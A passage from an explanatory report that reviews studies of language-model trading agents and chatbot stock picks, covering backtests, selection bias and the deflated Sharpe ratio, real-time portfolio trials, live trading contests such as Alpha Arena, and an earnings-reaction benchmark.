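
A system that searches for return signals by itself produced a much larger gain. Each signal is a formula that scores every stock each day, and the portfolio buys the stocks with the highest scores and sells short those with the lowest. In *Beyond Prompting*, Huang and Fan (2026) let a language model propose the formulas, each with an economic reason why it should work. The formulas use prices, trading volumes and market returns. One signal combines how heavily investors trade a stock with how fast that trading is growing.

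An ordinary program then tests each formula on past data and promotes it, discards it or keeps it for review, according to fixed thresholds. The model receives the results and proposes the next batch. Huang and Fan ran this loop on American stocks from 2004 to 2020, froze the 12 signals they report, and tested them on 2021 to 2024. A simple linear combination of the 12 earned 54.8% a year before costs, with a Sharpe ratio of 2.75. Trading costs of 0.03% of the amount traded reduced the ratio to 2.21.

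That result is far better than anything in StockBench, and it covers four years and thousands of stocks. Its credibility depends on how many formulas the system tried, what the language model's training data already contained, and how much it would cost to trade the portfolio.

### What happened over longer periods

Many published agents were tested over periods as short as StockBench's, and on fewer stocks. The reported results for TradingAgents, a team of agents that imitates a trading firm, cover three stocks over three months. Those for FinMem, an agent with a layered memory of past events, cover five stocks over six months. Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, built a backtest called FINSABER to see whether such results hold up over more years and companies.

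The replication first repeated FinMem's test on four companies, from October 2022 to April 2023, and ran FinAgent, an agent that uses tools and reads charts, on the same data. FinMem's developers had reported a gain of 61.8% on Tesla, in a half-year when the share lost 20.5%. In the replication, FinMem gained 19.9% with GPT-4o-mini and 5.3% with the larger GPT-4o. On Microsoft, the reported gain was 23.3%, while the replications returned −7.1% and +12.8%, and holding the share earned 21.2%. The earlier papers left out details such as the exact trading costs, so some of the gap may come from different models and settings. But a result that changes this much with the settings is weak evidence of skill.

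The researchers then extended the test of both agents to 2004–2024, or as far back as each share traded. On Tesla, FinMem earned 42.2% a year and FinAgent 59.8%, against 37.8% for holding the share. FinMem's Sharpe ratio of 0.64 was about the same as the share's 0.63, and FinAgent's was lower, at 0.55. On Netflix, FinMem earned 12.6% a year and FinAgent 16.8%, against 23.9% for holding the share. On Amazon and Microsoft, too, buy-and-hold or another conventional strategy matched or beat both agents.

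Even this test makes any strategy that buys stocks look better than it is, because Tesla, Netflix, Amazon and Microsoft are famous partly for having risen so much, and an investor in 2004 didn't know which companies would become famous. To avoid survivorship bias, the error that comes from testing only on companies that did well enough to still be around, Li and colleagues used several rules to pick stocks from the historical membership of the S&P 500, including companies that later left the stock market.

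Buying and holding 91 randomly picked stocks earned 6.7% a year, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.32. On the same stocks, FinMem lost 0.1% a year (Sharpe ratio −0.25) and FinAgent earned 4.5% (0.09). On 84 stocks that had recently risen, FinAgent earned more than buy-and-hold (14.0% against 9.9%), but its Sharpe ratio was lower (0.10 against 0.38). Li and colleagues conclude that the agents were too cautious when the market rose and too aggressive when it fell.

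The negative result is more convincing because most of those twenty years lie within the models' training data. Any help from memory should have raised the agents' returns, yet they still fell behind. The result's main weakness is that FinMem and FinAgent are early designs running on models that newer ones have since surpassed. They also trade each stock separately instead of managing a portfolio.

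### Six newer models in three markets

Wang tested newer models in rta-bench-1, the benchmark with the trading agent from the example at the start of this report. He ran it 91 times with six models over three contrasting periods: the rally from January to 11 November 2026, the bear market of 2022, and the crash and rebound of 2020. In a named run, the agent receives the real company names and dates. In a blind run, the program replaces each ticker with a code such as S01, each date with a day number, and each price with an index that starts at 100. It also masks the names in the headlines.

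The table gives the average return of each model's blind runs in percent, with its alpha in percent a year in brackets.

| Agent or comparison | 2026 rally | 2022 bear market | 2020 crash and rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +7.8 (+3.5) | −3.7 (−3.0) | +0.9 (−8.4) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +6.3 (−1.6) | −8.4 (−8.9) | +13.7 (−9.2) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +7.2 (−1.2) | −5.3 (−1.0) | +16.9 (−2.3) |
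| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +8.1 (+1.8) | +0.4 (−0.5) | +25.4 (+3.6) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +2.4 (−3.2) | +1.4 (0.0) | +7.4 (−2.6) |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | −0.6 (−8.7) | −1.6 (+2.7) | +10.6 (+7.7) |
| Trend-following rule | +19.0 | −5.9 | +67.4 |
| S&P 500 index fund | +12.1 | −18.6 | +17.2 |
| All 56 stocks in equal amounts | +11.4 | −12.4 | +40.1 |

In 2022, every model lost less than the index fund because the agents held cash. On an average day that year, only 44% of their money was in stocks. In 2026, holding cash made every model earn less than the index. A trend-following rule, which makes no forecast, earned more than every agent in both rising markets.

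The regression on market and factor exposures confirms this. In the median run, these exposures accounted for 78% of the return. None of the 91 alphas was statistically distinguishable from zero, and the largest t-statistic in either direction was 1.79. A single run can detect only a very large alpha, so the average over all runs is more informative. The average alpha was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to +0.1%. Trading costs may explain some of the shortfall, because they are deducted from the agents' returns but not from the factor returns.

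The interval is probably somewhat too narrow. Wang calculated it by resampling the 18 combinations of model and period, because repeated runs of one model in one period are not independent. But all six models traded the same three markets, so if they tend to make the same mistakes, the 18 combinations are not independent either.

Individual trades give a larger sample than whole runs. Wang ranked the runs' 9,101 purchases and sales against trades in random stocks from the same industry. The agents ranked at the 54th percentile on average, while an agent without skill should rank at the 50th. Seven runs were above the 95th percentile and six were below the 5th, compared with about four or five expected in each group by chance. The stocks that the agents sold beat the index by 0.32% over the next five days, so the agents tended to sell too early.

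They made the same mistake on a larger scale in 2020. At the market's peak on 19 February, the agents held an average of 69% of their money in stocks. At the low on 23 March they held 14%, and by the end of June, after most of the rebound, only 42%. This pattern is relevant to whether shared models make the same errors, because several different models sold during the same crash. They did so even in the blind runs, which hid dates and company names, so falling prices and the market readings in the prompt were enough to make them sell.

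The results also show that a single run is weak evidence of a model's performance. Two runs of the same model in the same period, differing only in the random seed, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. In 2026, the best model's average was only 8.7 points higher than the worst model's. Most rankings of trading agents based on a single run would therefore change if the developers repeated the test.

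Hiding the stocks' names had a smaller effect than one might expect. In 43 pairs of runs, the run with names shown returned 1.3 percentage points more than the run with names hidden, and its beta was 0.21 higher. The agents bought more stocks when they recognised them, but they did not choose better ones. GPT-5.6 Luna could recall many share price moves from 2022 when asked directly, but seeing the names did not improve its forecasts.

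Instructions in the prompt had a much clearer effect. When Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep at least 30% in cash in uncertain or falling markets, its share in stocks fell by 30.3 percentage points, with a drop in all six pairs of runs. No instruction he tried improved the choice of stocks. He advises developers to let the agent carry out a strategy whose value they can demonstrate some other way.

### What the headlines were worth

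All five models that traded regularly preferred stocks with good news. Yet the news score in the prompt had a rank correlation of 0.004 with returns over the next five days. To see whether reading the news helped, Wang reran two of the models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash, without headlines. He also ran them with the headlines swapped between companies, so that an agent considering one stock read news about another.

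Across 18 pairs of runs, removing the headlines changed the return by −0.3 points, with an interval from −3.4 to +2.7. Swapping them changed it by −2.2 points, with an interval from −5.3 to +1.1. Neither change is distinguishable from zero, although the intervals are wide enough that the headlines could have added a few points. The agents gave the news as the reason for 29% of their decisions in the normal runs, but bad news about a stock they held made little difference to whether they sold it. They sold 31.4% of such stocks when they could read the headlines and 31.2% when they could not, presumably because the price had already fallen.

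A backtest can easily overstate the value of news if it matches headlines to prices by calendar date, as many researchers do. It then treats a headline published at 16:05 as known at that day's 16:00 close. On the 2026 data, Wang tested a simple rule that buys a stock for a day after the company beats earnings estimates or raises its forecast, and sells it short after the opposite. The rule earned 32.0 basis points (hundredths of a percent) per trade when he matched headlines by date and priced trades from one close to the next, but lost 6.7 when he used the minute of publication and traded at the next morning's open.

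The difference comes from the 178 headlines published after the close. The backtest earned 103.0 basis points per trade on these headlines when it matched them by date, because it bought before the announcement, but lost 8.3 basis points per trade when it matched them by publication time. Testing after the training cutoff does not prevent this error, because it does not depend on what a language model remembers.

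To catch such leaks, Wang replays an agent's recorded replies on a copy of the market in which random data replace every price and headline after a chosen day. If any prompt before that day changes, information from the future has leaked into it. His program originally used days at fixed points in each period. In 2026 the agents traded on none of those days, so the program missed every one-day leak he had planted there. When he moved the checks to days when the agents traded, they caught all 48 planted leaks.

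Rta-bench-1 is the most careful of these backtests, but it covers a narrow case. It tested nothing larger than mid-size commercial models. All the models received the same basic prompt, made decisions once every five days, and had no tools or long-term memory. It ran the three Claude models with one seed per period. The 56 stocks are among the largest in America today, and prices for such companies absorb news quickly. Lopez-Lira and Tang found most of the value of headlines among the smallest companies, so the two studies are compatible. An agent with its own data, or one that trades small companies within minutes, might still have alpha that this benchmark would not detect.

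### Choosing the best of many trials

Wang reported every run. A developer who wants an impressive result can instead try many strategies and publish only the best one. This problem predates language models, but they make each trial much easier to run.

Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 strategies with no skill on the same five years of data. Each strategy's true Sharpe ratio is zero, but its measured ratio varies by luck, with a standard error of about 1/√5, or 0.45. The highest of the 1,000 measured ratios will on average be about 3.2 standard errors above zero, a Sharpe ratio of 1.45. Anyone who sees only that strategy will calculate a t-statistic of 3.2 and conclude that luck is very unlikely.

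The best result rises with the number of trials, and it rises faster when the test is short:

| Worthless strategies tried | Average best result, in standard errors | Sharpe ratio over five years | Sharpe ratio over one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.45 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 4.9 |

These figures assume that the strategies are independent. A thousand small variations on one rule produce a lower maximum because their returns mostly rise and fall together.

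A person who designs and programs strategies by hand may take months to try a hundred. Gencay (2026) points out in *What survives honest evaluation?* that an agent that proposes, tests and refines strategies in a loop can run dozens of backtests before its operator sees any results. Developers of trading agents can also select from many results, though this is less obvious. In *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a developer who combines four prompts with three memory settings and so has 12 versions to choose from. If the developer runs each version five times and publishes the best single run, that run has been selected from 60. FinMem's developers chose the agent's attitude to risk by comparing returns in the test period itself.

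Repeating a run does not correct for this. Five runs of one version show how much the result depends on the model's random choices, but they give no information about the 11 versions the developer tried and dropped.

### Raising the bar

One reply is to demand more from a strategy that won a larger contest. Bailey and López de Prado proposed the deflated Sharpe ratio for this purpose in 2014. It begins by estimating how high the best of N worthless strategies would score:

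threshold = s × [(1 − γ) × z(1 − 1/N) + γ × z(1 − 1/(e × N))]

Here s is the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across the trials, γ is a constant of about 0.577, and e is about 2.718. z(p) is the value that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 stays below with probability p. For 1,000 trials, the two z values are 3.09 and 3.38, and the bracket comes to 3.26, close to the exact average of 3.24.

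The next step compares the winner with that threshold instead of with zero:

deflated Sharpe ratio = Φ[(SR − threshold) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − skew × SR + (kurt − 1)/4 × SR²)]

SR is the winner's Sharpe ratio per day, T is the number of days, and Φ turns the result into a probability. The denominator adjusts for the shape of the return distribution. Skew is negative when large losses are more common than large gains, and kurt is high when extreme days are frequent. Negative skew and high kurt each make a given Sharpe ratio less reliable.

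A strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.0 over five years and normally distributed returns has a t-statistic of about 4.5. If it was the only strategy anyone tried, luck is practically ruled out. If it was the best of 1,000 strategies whose Sharpe ratios differed only by luck, the best would be expected to reach 1.46 a year by luck alone. The deflated Sharpe ratio is then about 0.89, below the usual threshold of 0.95.

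Gencay built this correction into a search system that records every strategy it tests. Two language models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, assembled strategies from a fixed menu of components for 453 American stocks and, separately, for 39 funds. The backtests included realistic costs. The system also splits the data into 16 blocks and divides the blocks into two halves in every possible way. For each division, it finds the best-performing strategy in one half and checks whether that strategy ranks below the median in the other.

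In searches of up to 100 candidates, the evaluation rejected every strategy that the models found. It accepted passive portfolios, so the standard could be met. But a rejected strategy may still be useful. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5, which would be useful to many investors, needs about 11 years to have an even chance of passing if it is the only one tested, and about 96 years if it has to beat the threshold for 1,000 trials. A researcher who writes down one hypothesis in advance therefore has a much better chance of confirming a modest effect than one who searches widely.

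Gencay also deliberately included a strategy that used future data. It had a Sharpe ratio of 35 and passed the statistical tests easily. Deflating the Sharpe ratio corrects for luck, but this strategy's returns came from leaked data, so researchers have to prevent leaks separately.

The correction also needs an honest count of the trials, which outsiders can rarely check. Using a language model makes the count harder still, because the model was trained on decades of research into which signals worked in the American stock market. Its first suggestion already draws on thousands of tests that other people ran on much of the same data.

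### How often researchers apply these safeguards

*Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (Zhang, 2026) examined 91 papers on language models in trading, 75 of which contained a trading test. Zhang fixed the list of papers, the questions and his predictions before the coding began. Of the 75, 51% deducted no trading costs, and only 9% estimated costs from data. The median test lasted 12 months. In 51 papers, the test period was not known to fall after the model's training cutoff, and 50 of those had no safeguard against the model using memorized outcomes.

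On closer inspection, the results on selection were only slightly better than Zhang had predicted. Seven papers adjusted a result for the number of trials. Another 23 reported a count, but 13 of these counted repeated runs, not how many strategies were tried. Five papers included trading costs, a safeguard against the model remembering past data, and a reported count. Among the 13 papers that gave a usable Sharpe ratio in the abstract or conclusion, the median was 2.0. The best of about 30 worthless strategies would, on average, have a similar ratio in a one-year test.

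Language models coded the papers for this audit, and a second pass over 18 of them agreed with the first in at least 89% of cases on every question. Zhang also sells research tools in this field, and his collection of papers is not a random sample. But Xu and colleagues reviewed 18 well-known studies by a different method and found no correction for multiple trials and no backtest that described what happens when a company leaves the market. According to *Can a search hold its own bar?* (2026), current automated systems for discovering strategies do not adjust their results down for the number of trials either.

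### Does the automated signal search pass?

Huang and Fan rely mainly on holdout data, the other standard way to address the selection problem. The researcher sets aside part of the data, runs the search on the rest, and tests only the final choice on the held-out part. The number of strategies rejected during the search therefore cannot inflate this result. This protection works only once, because if the researcher looks at the result, changes the system and tests again, the holdout becomes part of the search.

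Huang and Fan's system needed a holdout because its selection thresholds were not strict enough on their own. They mention thousands of implicit tests during the search and require a t-statistic above 3, which one or two of 1,000 worthless signals would exceed by luck. They do not state in the main text how many candidates the system tried, and they did not calculate a deflated Sharpe ratio. They describe their other selection criteria, such as a limit on trading volume, as a rough substitute for one.

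The holdout results are nevertheless too strong to be luck. A Sharpe ratio of 2.75 over four years corresponds to a t-statistic of 5.5, higher than the best of a million worthless strategies would reach on average. Five of the 12 individual signals kept an alpha with a t-statistic above 3, another two were above 2, and one lost money. If all 12 had been worthless, the chance of any exceeding 3 would have been below 2%.

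The program selected signals using data up to 2020, but it is harder to rule out that the language model proposing them had read about later years. The main text doesn't name the model. Knowing which kinds of trading pattern continued to work after 2020 could be enough to steer its suggestions, even if it remembered no share prices. Huang and Fan treat the model's knowledge of finance as a protection against false discoveries, because it leads to signals that make economic sense. But some of that knowledge may have come from the test period, 2021 to 2024.

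Trading costs are the more immediate problem for an investor. The portfolio trades about 110% of its value every day, or roughly 277 times its value in a year, so each 0.01% of cost per dollar traded lowers the annual return by 2.8 percentage points. Before costs, the return averaged about 45% a year without compounding. The assumed cost of 0.03% reduces it by about 8 points. A cost of 0.10% reduces it by 28 points and lowers the Sharpe ratio to about 1.1, and a cost of 0.16% eliminates the return.

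A cost of 0.03% is low for this portfolio, which gives equal weight to small and large companies with share prices of at least $5 and sells many of them short. The assumed cost covers commissions and the gap between buying and selling prices, but not the fee for borrowing shares or the price impact of large orders. The paper also gives the total gain after costs over the four years as 306% in one place and about 75% in another.

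The signals probably did predict returns between 2021 and 2024, but it is uncertain whether the model could have found them without hindsight and whether anyone could have traded them at a profit. Huang and Fan could test for hindsight by running the same search with a model whose knowledge ends in 2020. They could also freeze the 12 signals and record how they perform from now on.

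## Forecasts and portfolios recorded in real time

A real-time trial needs no masks or point-in-time models, because the model's training data cannot include events that have not happened yet. The trial also limits the model to the news, list of companies and software available to investors at the time, which removes several other errors that inflate backtests.

Luck and a rising market can still produce a good result. In *AIs and Short-term Stock Picks*, LeCompte asked five chatbots on 20 April 2025 for five shares to buy and five to sell short. Over the following month, the shares to buy gained 17% on average, but a fund tracking the Nasdaq 100 gained 18.5%, and the shares picked for short selling gained 43%.

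A real-time record also doesn't show how many other trials the developer ran and left out. Even with a single trial, a researcher can look at the results before deciding how many stocks the portfolio should hold, how long it should hold them and when the trial ends. To prevent this, researchers have to publish the trading rule in advance as well as the forecasts.

### A thousand stocks scored every night

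The most favourable result comes from a trial in which the model did its own research. In *Autonomous Market Intelligence*, Chen and Pu (2026) had an unnamed leading American chatbot assess every stock in the Russell 1000, an index of about a thousand of the largest American companies. From April 2025, after each day's market close, they gave the chatbot's latest version the same prompt for every stock. The chatbot chose its own web searches, read news and social media posts, and scored the stock from −5 (strong sell) to +5 (strong buy) for six periods ranging from one day to one year. By January 2026 they had almost 156,000 sets of scores.

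Each morning a hypothetical portfolio bought the 20 stocks with the highest one-day scores at the opening price, with more money in larger companies, and held them until the next morning's open. It gained about 50% in nine months, compared with 26% for the index. After adjusting for the market and five other factors, Chen and Pu found an alpha of 0.184% a day, or about 46% a year, with a t-statistic of 2.46. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 9% to 83% a year.

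Although this portfolio replaced 57% of its stocks on an average day, trading costs are a much smaller problem for it than for Lopez-Lira and Tang's headline portfolio. The gap between buying and selling prices averaged only 0.016%, so even replacing every stock every day would have cost less than a tenth of the alpha. A large fund's trades would also move prices against it, adding to its costs.

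Only the top of the ranking was clearly useful. The alpha fell to 0.118% a day for the 100 highest-ranked stocks and was close to zero for those ranked around 100th. The returns of the lowest-ranked stocks were statistically indistinguishable from the market's. Chen and Pu suggest that good news is usually clear, while companies disguise bad news and small investors on social media encourage each other to buy after a fall.

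That explanation may be premature, because the chatbot may have had some ability to spot losers. The 20 lowest-ranked stocks had an estimated alpha of about −0.13% a day, not much smaller in size than the gain at the top, and their portfolio ended the period near its starting value while the index rose by a quarter. But the 50 and the 100 lowest-ranked stocks kept up with the market, and nine months of data is too little to tell whether the chatbot had this ability.

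The size of the main result is also in doubt. The paper's text gives the figures above and a Sharpe ratio of 2.43, but its regression tables show an alpha of 0.334% a day, a t-statistic of 2.96 and a Sharpe ratio of 3.23. The lower figures in the text fit the reported 50% gain better, because the average daily return in the tables would have compounded to more than 70%.

Both sets of figures give the portfolio a beta of only 0.3 to 0.35, which is hard to believe when it held Broadcom, Nvidia and Microsoft on more than half of the days. In the simplest regressions, the 100 highest-ranked stocks have a beta of 0.43 and the 100 lowest-ranked 0.42, although the average for the whole market, weighted by company size, has to be 1. A likely cause is that the portfolio's returns run from one morning's open to the next, while the standard published factor returns run from close to close. Part of each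 market move then falls on a different day in the regression, which makes the beta too low. Chen and Pu do not mention correcting for this.

In a rising market, underestimating a portfolio's beta overstates its alpha. The index gained about 0.15% a day during the trial, and the portfolio beat it by about 0.11 percentage points a day. The alpha would be about 0.11% a day if the true beta was 1 and about 0.07% if it was 1.3, before adjusting for the portfolio's tilt toward growth stocks. This rough calculation removes about half of the published alpha. The rest would still be an excellent return, but it might not be distinguishable from luck.

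The chatbot's inconsistency probably hurt the portfolio's performance. Chen and Pu asked it about each of 30 stocks some 350 times. They randomly split the answers for each stock and day into two halves, and the averages of the halves had a correlation of 0.94. But the portfolio used only one answer per stock and day, and these answers had a correlation of only 0.63 with the averages. Some stocks must have reached the top 20 by chance, so a portfolio based on repeated questions might do better.

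A t-statistic of 2.46 is about what the best of 100 worthless strategies would reach on average. Chen and Pu ran one large trial, and their results are in the same direction across portfolio sizes, although the portfolios overlap heavily. But many people were testing chatbots on shares in 2025, and those with poor results had less reason to write them up. The published results end in January 2026. Chen and Pu are continuing the record online, and the later months will be a stronger test if the portfolio rule stays the same.

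### What chatbots recommend to households

Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026), in *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, studied the simpler requests that an ordinary investor might make. They collected recommendations from several models every day and found no statistically significant abnormal return.

Altiorem's *AI managed household portfolios*, a summary of the paper, reports that the researchers began on 22 August 2025 and used versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Some prompts asked for a portfolio that would beat a market index over one year, and others asked the model to manage an existing portfolio day to day.

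The models recommended risky portfolios with few stocks. ChatGPT 5.0 chose about 20 and put 18–20% of the money into Nvidia, so a 30% fall in the stock would have cut the portfolio's value by about 6%. Gemini typically chose four or five stocks. Chipmakers made up 40.9% of the portfolios on average, and the average beta was 1.6. When the researchers later asked for a beta between 0.9 and 1.1, the portfolios stayed near the top of that range. The portfolios also became more concentrated as the models managed them, according to ThinkAdvisor.

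Carlin and colleagues conclude that the models choose stocks mainly by how much media attention the companies get. The recommended companies averaged 156,800 news articles each, compared with 16,500 for the average company in the data. Their explanation is plausible because the models learn from text. But journalists write most about large companies and those whose shares have recently risen, and the models favoured both kinds, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect comes from the coverage itself.

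Over six months, the recommended stocks beat the S&P 500 by 1.75 percentage points, a statistically significant lead. When the researchers compared each stock with companies of similar size, past returns and book-to-market ratio, the lead fell to 0.64 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Even the original lead was small for the risk. If the index rises by 5%, a portfolio with a beta of 1.6 should beat it by about 3 points without any skill in stock picking.

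### Trading contests

Several groups have let models trade continuously at live prices. Alpha Arena, run by the American startup Nof1, is the best-known contest because its models trade with real money. In the first round, held in October and November 2025, six models each received $10,000 to trade cryptocurrency futures, contracts that follow the price of a coin. According to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), a Chinese review of both rounds, all the models received the same prompt and price data, but no news. They could take positions worth up to 20 times their own money.

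After 17 days, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max had gained 22.3% and DeepSeek v3.1 had gained 4.9%. Losses were 30.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 45.3% for Grok 4, 56.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.7% for GPT-5. At the maximum leverage, a 5% price move in the wrong direction wipes out the stake, so these results depend heavily on how much each model bet. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* reports that Claude rarely bet on falling prices, while Grok, GPT-5 and Gemini did so more often.

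In the second round, which began on 20 November 2025, eight models traded tokens that track six technology stocks and the Nasdaq 100. Each model had four accounts of $10,000: one with no extra rules, one with strict limits on losses, one with access to its rivals' results, and one with looser limits on leverage. Only 6 of the 32 accounts made a profit, and all 32 together lost about a third of their money in two weeks, according to a Bloomberg article carried by ThinkAdvisor (2026).

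The best account belonged to Grok 4.20, which gained 34.6% when it could see its rivals' results and 12.1% across its four accounts. Grok made 158 trades in the winning account, while Qwen made 1,418 with the same prompt. If every trade had been worth $10,000 and cost 0.05%, the fee in Wang's backtests, Qwen would have paid about $7,100 and Grok about $800. Neither rank nor trading habits had carried over from the first round, which Qwen won with only 43 trades and in which an earlier version of Grok lost almost half its money.

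Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, says that language models need sophisticated software around them to make money. He has a commercial interest in this view, because Nof1 plans to offer a platform where small investors can build trading agents. Sina reports that the next season, which is meant to test Nof1's own models over a longer period, had not started by late November 2026.

FT Alphaville's *Claude, make me rich* points out that two weeks is far too short to test any strategy. The other contests ran somewhat longer, with less leverage or none. In *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025), 21 models traded for 50 days with simulated money. One portfolio could hold 15 large American stocks and cash. Another could hold contracts on Polymarket, a betting exchange where the price of a contract reflects the probability of an event, such as a recession in 2025. Each model chose the percentage to hold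 in each asset, and there were no trading costs.

Yu and colleagues found that models with high scores on LMArena, a general ranking of chatbots, did not earn higher returns. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) reports a similar result. In a trial that started in April 2026, ten models traded mainly currencies for six weeks. Their returns ranged from +9.9% for Qwen to −15.1% for DeepSeek, and their ranking by return did not match the school's earlier ranking of their reasoning ability.

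Such short contests could easily miss a real connection between general ability and returns. Suppose one model's alpha is 4 percentage points a year higher than another's, and luck moves the gap between them by 10 points in a typical year. Over 50 trading days, the better model is expected to lead by 0.8 points, but luck typically moves the gap by about 4.5 points, so the worse model will win more than four times in ten.

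Agent Market Arena varied the software around the model as well as the model itself. Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *When Agents Trade*, combined four agent designs with five models and let each of the 20 combinations trade two stocks and two cryptocurrencies separately. The agents made one decision a day in August and September 2025. Qian and colleagues conclude that the agents consistently beat buying and holding, but their results don't support this:

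| Asset | Return from holding | Best return among the 20 combinations | Combinations that beat holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | +46.9% | +40.8% | 0 |
| BioMarin (a drug company) | −6.9% | +23.7% | 16 |
| Bitcoin | +0.7% | +5.0% | 2 |
| Ether | +18.6% | +39.7% | 5 |

The agents beat buying and holding in 23 of 80 cases, and 16 of those were on the one asset that fell. The return formula leaves out trading costs. It also gives an agent that replies "hold" a return of zero for the day, even though the rules let it keep its position.

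Qian and colleagues also find that the agent's design affected returns more than the choice of model did. One design, which imitates a hedge fund with many specialised agents, produced exactly the same return on each asset with all five models, including a 29.2% loss on Tesla and a 39.7% gain on Ether. In that design, the software evidently determined the outcome regardless of the model. Two institutions using different models might therefore still make identical trades, and so the same errors, if they bought the same agent software.

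Flat Circle, a blog, tracked 11 trading contests between AI models and found at least one profitable model in each, but the median model made money in only two, according to ThinkAdvisor. An organiser can therefore advertise a winner even when the median model fails to make money. The blog's author, Jim Moran, considers most of the contests too short and noisy to support firm conclusions. He also thinks the same agents would do better inside a hedge fund, with private research and cheaper execution.

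### Explaining the reaction to earnings

Scoring thousands of separate judgements instead of a few account balances can avoid much of this noise. Koijen and Levy (2026), in *Assessing the Benefits of Optimized Agentic AI Systems for Asset Pricing*, use earnings announcements, which number more than 2,000 every quarter. As each announcement comes out, a model reads the transcript of the company's earnings call, or a summary of it, and predicts how the share price will react over a short window, such as one day.

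The score is R-squared, the share of the variation in price reactions that the predictions account for:

R² = 1 − (variation left unexplained / total variation)

R-squared would be 100% if the predictions explained all the variation in reactions and 0% if they explained none. The traditional measure, the earnings surprise, is the difference between reported earnings and analysts' forecasts, and it explains up to about 8% of the variation. When Koijen and Levy added the language models' predictions to the earnings surprise, R-squared rose to 11–16%, depending on the model. Summaries about one twenty-eighth as long as the transcripts did almost as well, at 11–15%.

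They then used two automatic methods to improve the systems based on past mistakes. One method, GEPA, rewrites the prompt. The most important lesson it added was that good news is usually already in the price. The new prompt includes an instruction to treat record profits and 20% growth as neutral for most companies, because investors expected them. This reduced the average squared error by about 30% but hardly increased R-squared, because GEPA mainly corrected a general tendency to predict too high, which the regression behind R-squared already adjusts for.

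The other method, ACE, which builds up a rulebook, was more successful. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, it raised R-squared to between 17% and 19%. One rule predicts a fall when an unprofitable company reports revenue growth above 30% but its losses do not shrink. People can read such rules and judge whether they make economic sense, which is an advantage over most statistical models. Some look too specific to be useful again. One applies only if a company has record margins that partly come from one-off gains, an operational failure in the same quarter, and a fall of more than 15% in a major region.

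With 2,000 independent announcements, the standard error of an R-squared of 15% is about 1.5 percentage points, so the improvement from 8% to 16% is much too large to be luck. The further increase from optimisation is less certain. Koijen and Levy plan to update the results every earnings season. In July 2026, they and the trading firm Optiver opened the benchmark to the public, and more than 200 people joined within days.

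A high score on this benchmark does not mean that an investor could make money by following the model's predictions. Suppose a share closes at $100, the company publishes poor results that evening, and the share opens at $94 the next morning. A model that reads the transcript overnight and predicts a fall of 6% is exactly right, but an investor who follows the prediction can only sell at $94 and earns nothing unless the price keeps falling. GPT-4's scores for earnings news had the same limitation.

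Explaining reactions to announcements could be profitable for a trader who can act within seconds or an investor who can forecast what a company will announce. Models show some ability to make such forecasts. ThinkAdvisor reports that ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of earnings estimates 68% of the time in the last quarter of 2025, in a benchmark run by Intelligent Alpha, a firm with its own AI-driven fund. Other investors may have expected the same, however.

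### Why the trials disagree

The contests and the stock-picking studies disagree mostly because they measure different things. An Alpha Arena account could lose half its value through leverage and fees even if its model chose slightly better stocks than average. Contests with few assets also contain few independent bets. Agent Market Arena reports 80 results, but they all depend on the same four price histories. One of the four, Tesla, rose 47%, so it was almost impossible for an agent that sometimes sold to do better than holding the stock.

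Chen and Pu's disagreement with Carlin and colleagues is harder to explain, because both teams tested chatbots on American stocks in 2025 and the chatbots favoured many of the same large technology companies. Chen and Pu's alpha of 0.184% a day would add up to about 23% in six months, but Carlin and colleagues' adjusted figure is 0.64%. The method of adjustment explains only part of the gap, because even before any adjustment Chen and Pu's portfolio beat its index by 24 percentage points in nine months, while Carlin and colleagues' household portfolios beat theirs by less than 2 in six.

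One reason may be the holding period. Chen and Pu's portfolio used fresh scores every day. The Sharpe ratio fell from 2.43 for portfolios based on one-day scores to 1.22 for one-week scores and 0.49 for one-month scores. A signal that lasts a few days would hardly show up in a portfolio held for six months. But Carlin and colleagues also found no significant abnormal return when the models managed the portfolios actively. Those portfolios changed much more slowly than Chen and Pu's, with a daily turnover of 3% to 9%, according to Altiorem, so they may have missed most of a short-lived signal.

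The prompts also differ. A chatbot asked to name a portfolio can just list famous companies, but Chen and Pu's chatbot had to research every stock in the index. Some of its highest average scores went to less famous companies, such as the building contractors Comfort Systems and EMCOR. Researching every stock should give a model more chance to find something other investors have missed. It may not explain much of the reported return, though, because the portfolio put most money into the largest companies. A version with equal amounts in all 20 stocks would show whether the lesser-known picks did well.

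The start dates may matter as much as the methods. Chen and Pu's trial started in April 2025, at the beginning of the rally in which LeCompte's Nasdaq fund gained 18.5% in a month. Carlin and colleagues started four months later. If most of Chen and Pu's lead came from those early months, a preference for technology stocks could explain much of it. However, Chen and Pu say the lead grew steadily throughout the trial, which counts against this explanation.

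Researchers could resolve part of the disagreement using Chen and Pu's stored scores, without a new trial. They could calculate the top-20 portfolio's return from late August 2025 onwards, compare each stock with similar companies as Carlin and colleagues did, and measure the market over the same hours as the portfolio. If a large alpha remained, the daily web research would be the most likely source.

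## Controlled tests of financial reasoning and financial modelling

Controlled tests can show why a model chose its stocks, which a portfolio's return rarely does. The researcher changes one input, keeps everything else the same and observes how the answer changes. In other tests, the model does a task that an expert can check, such as building a spreadsheet, and the researcher traces each mistake to its cause.

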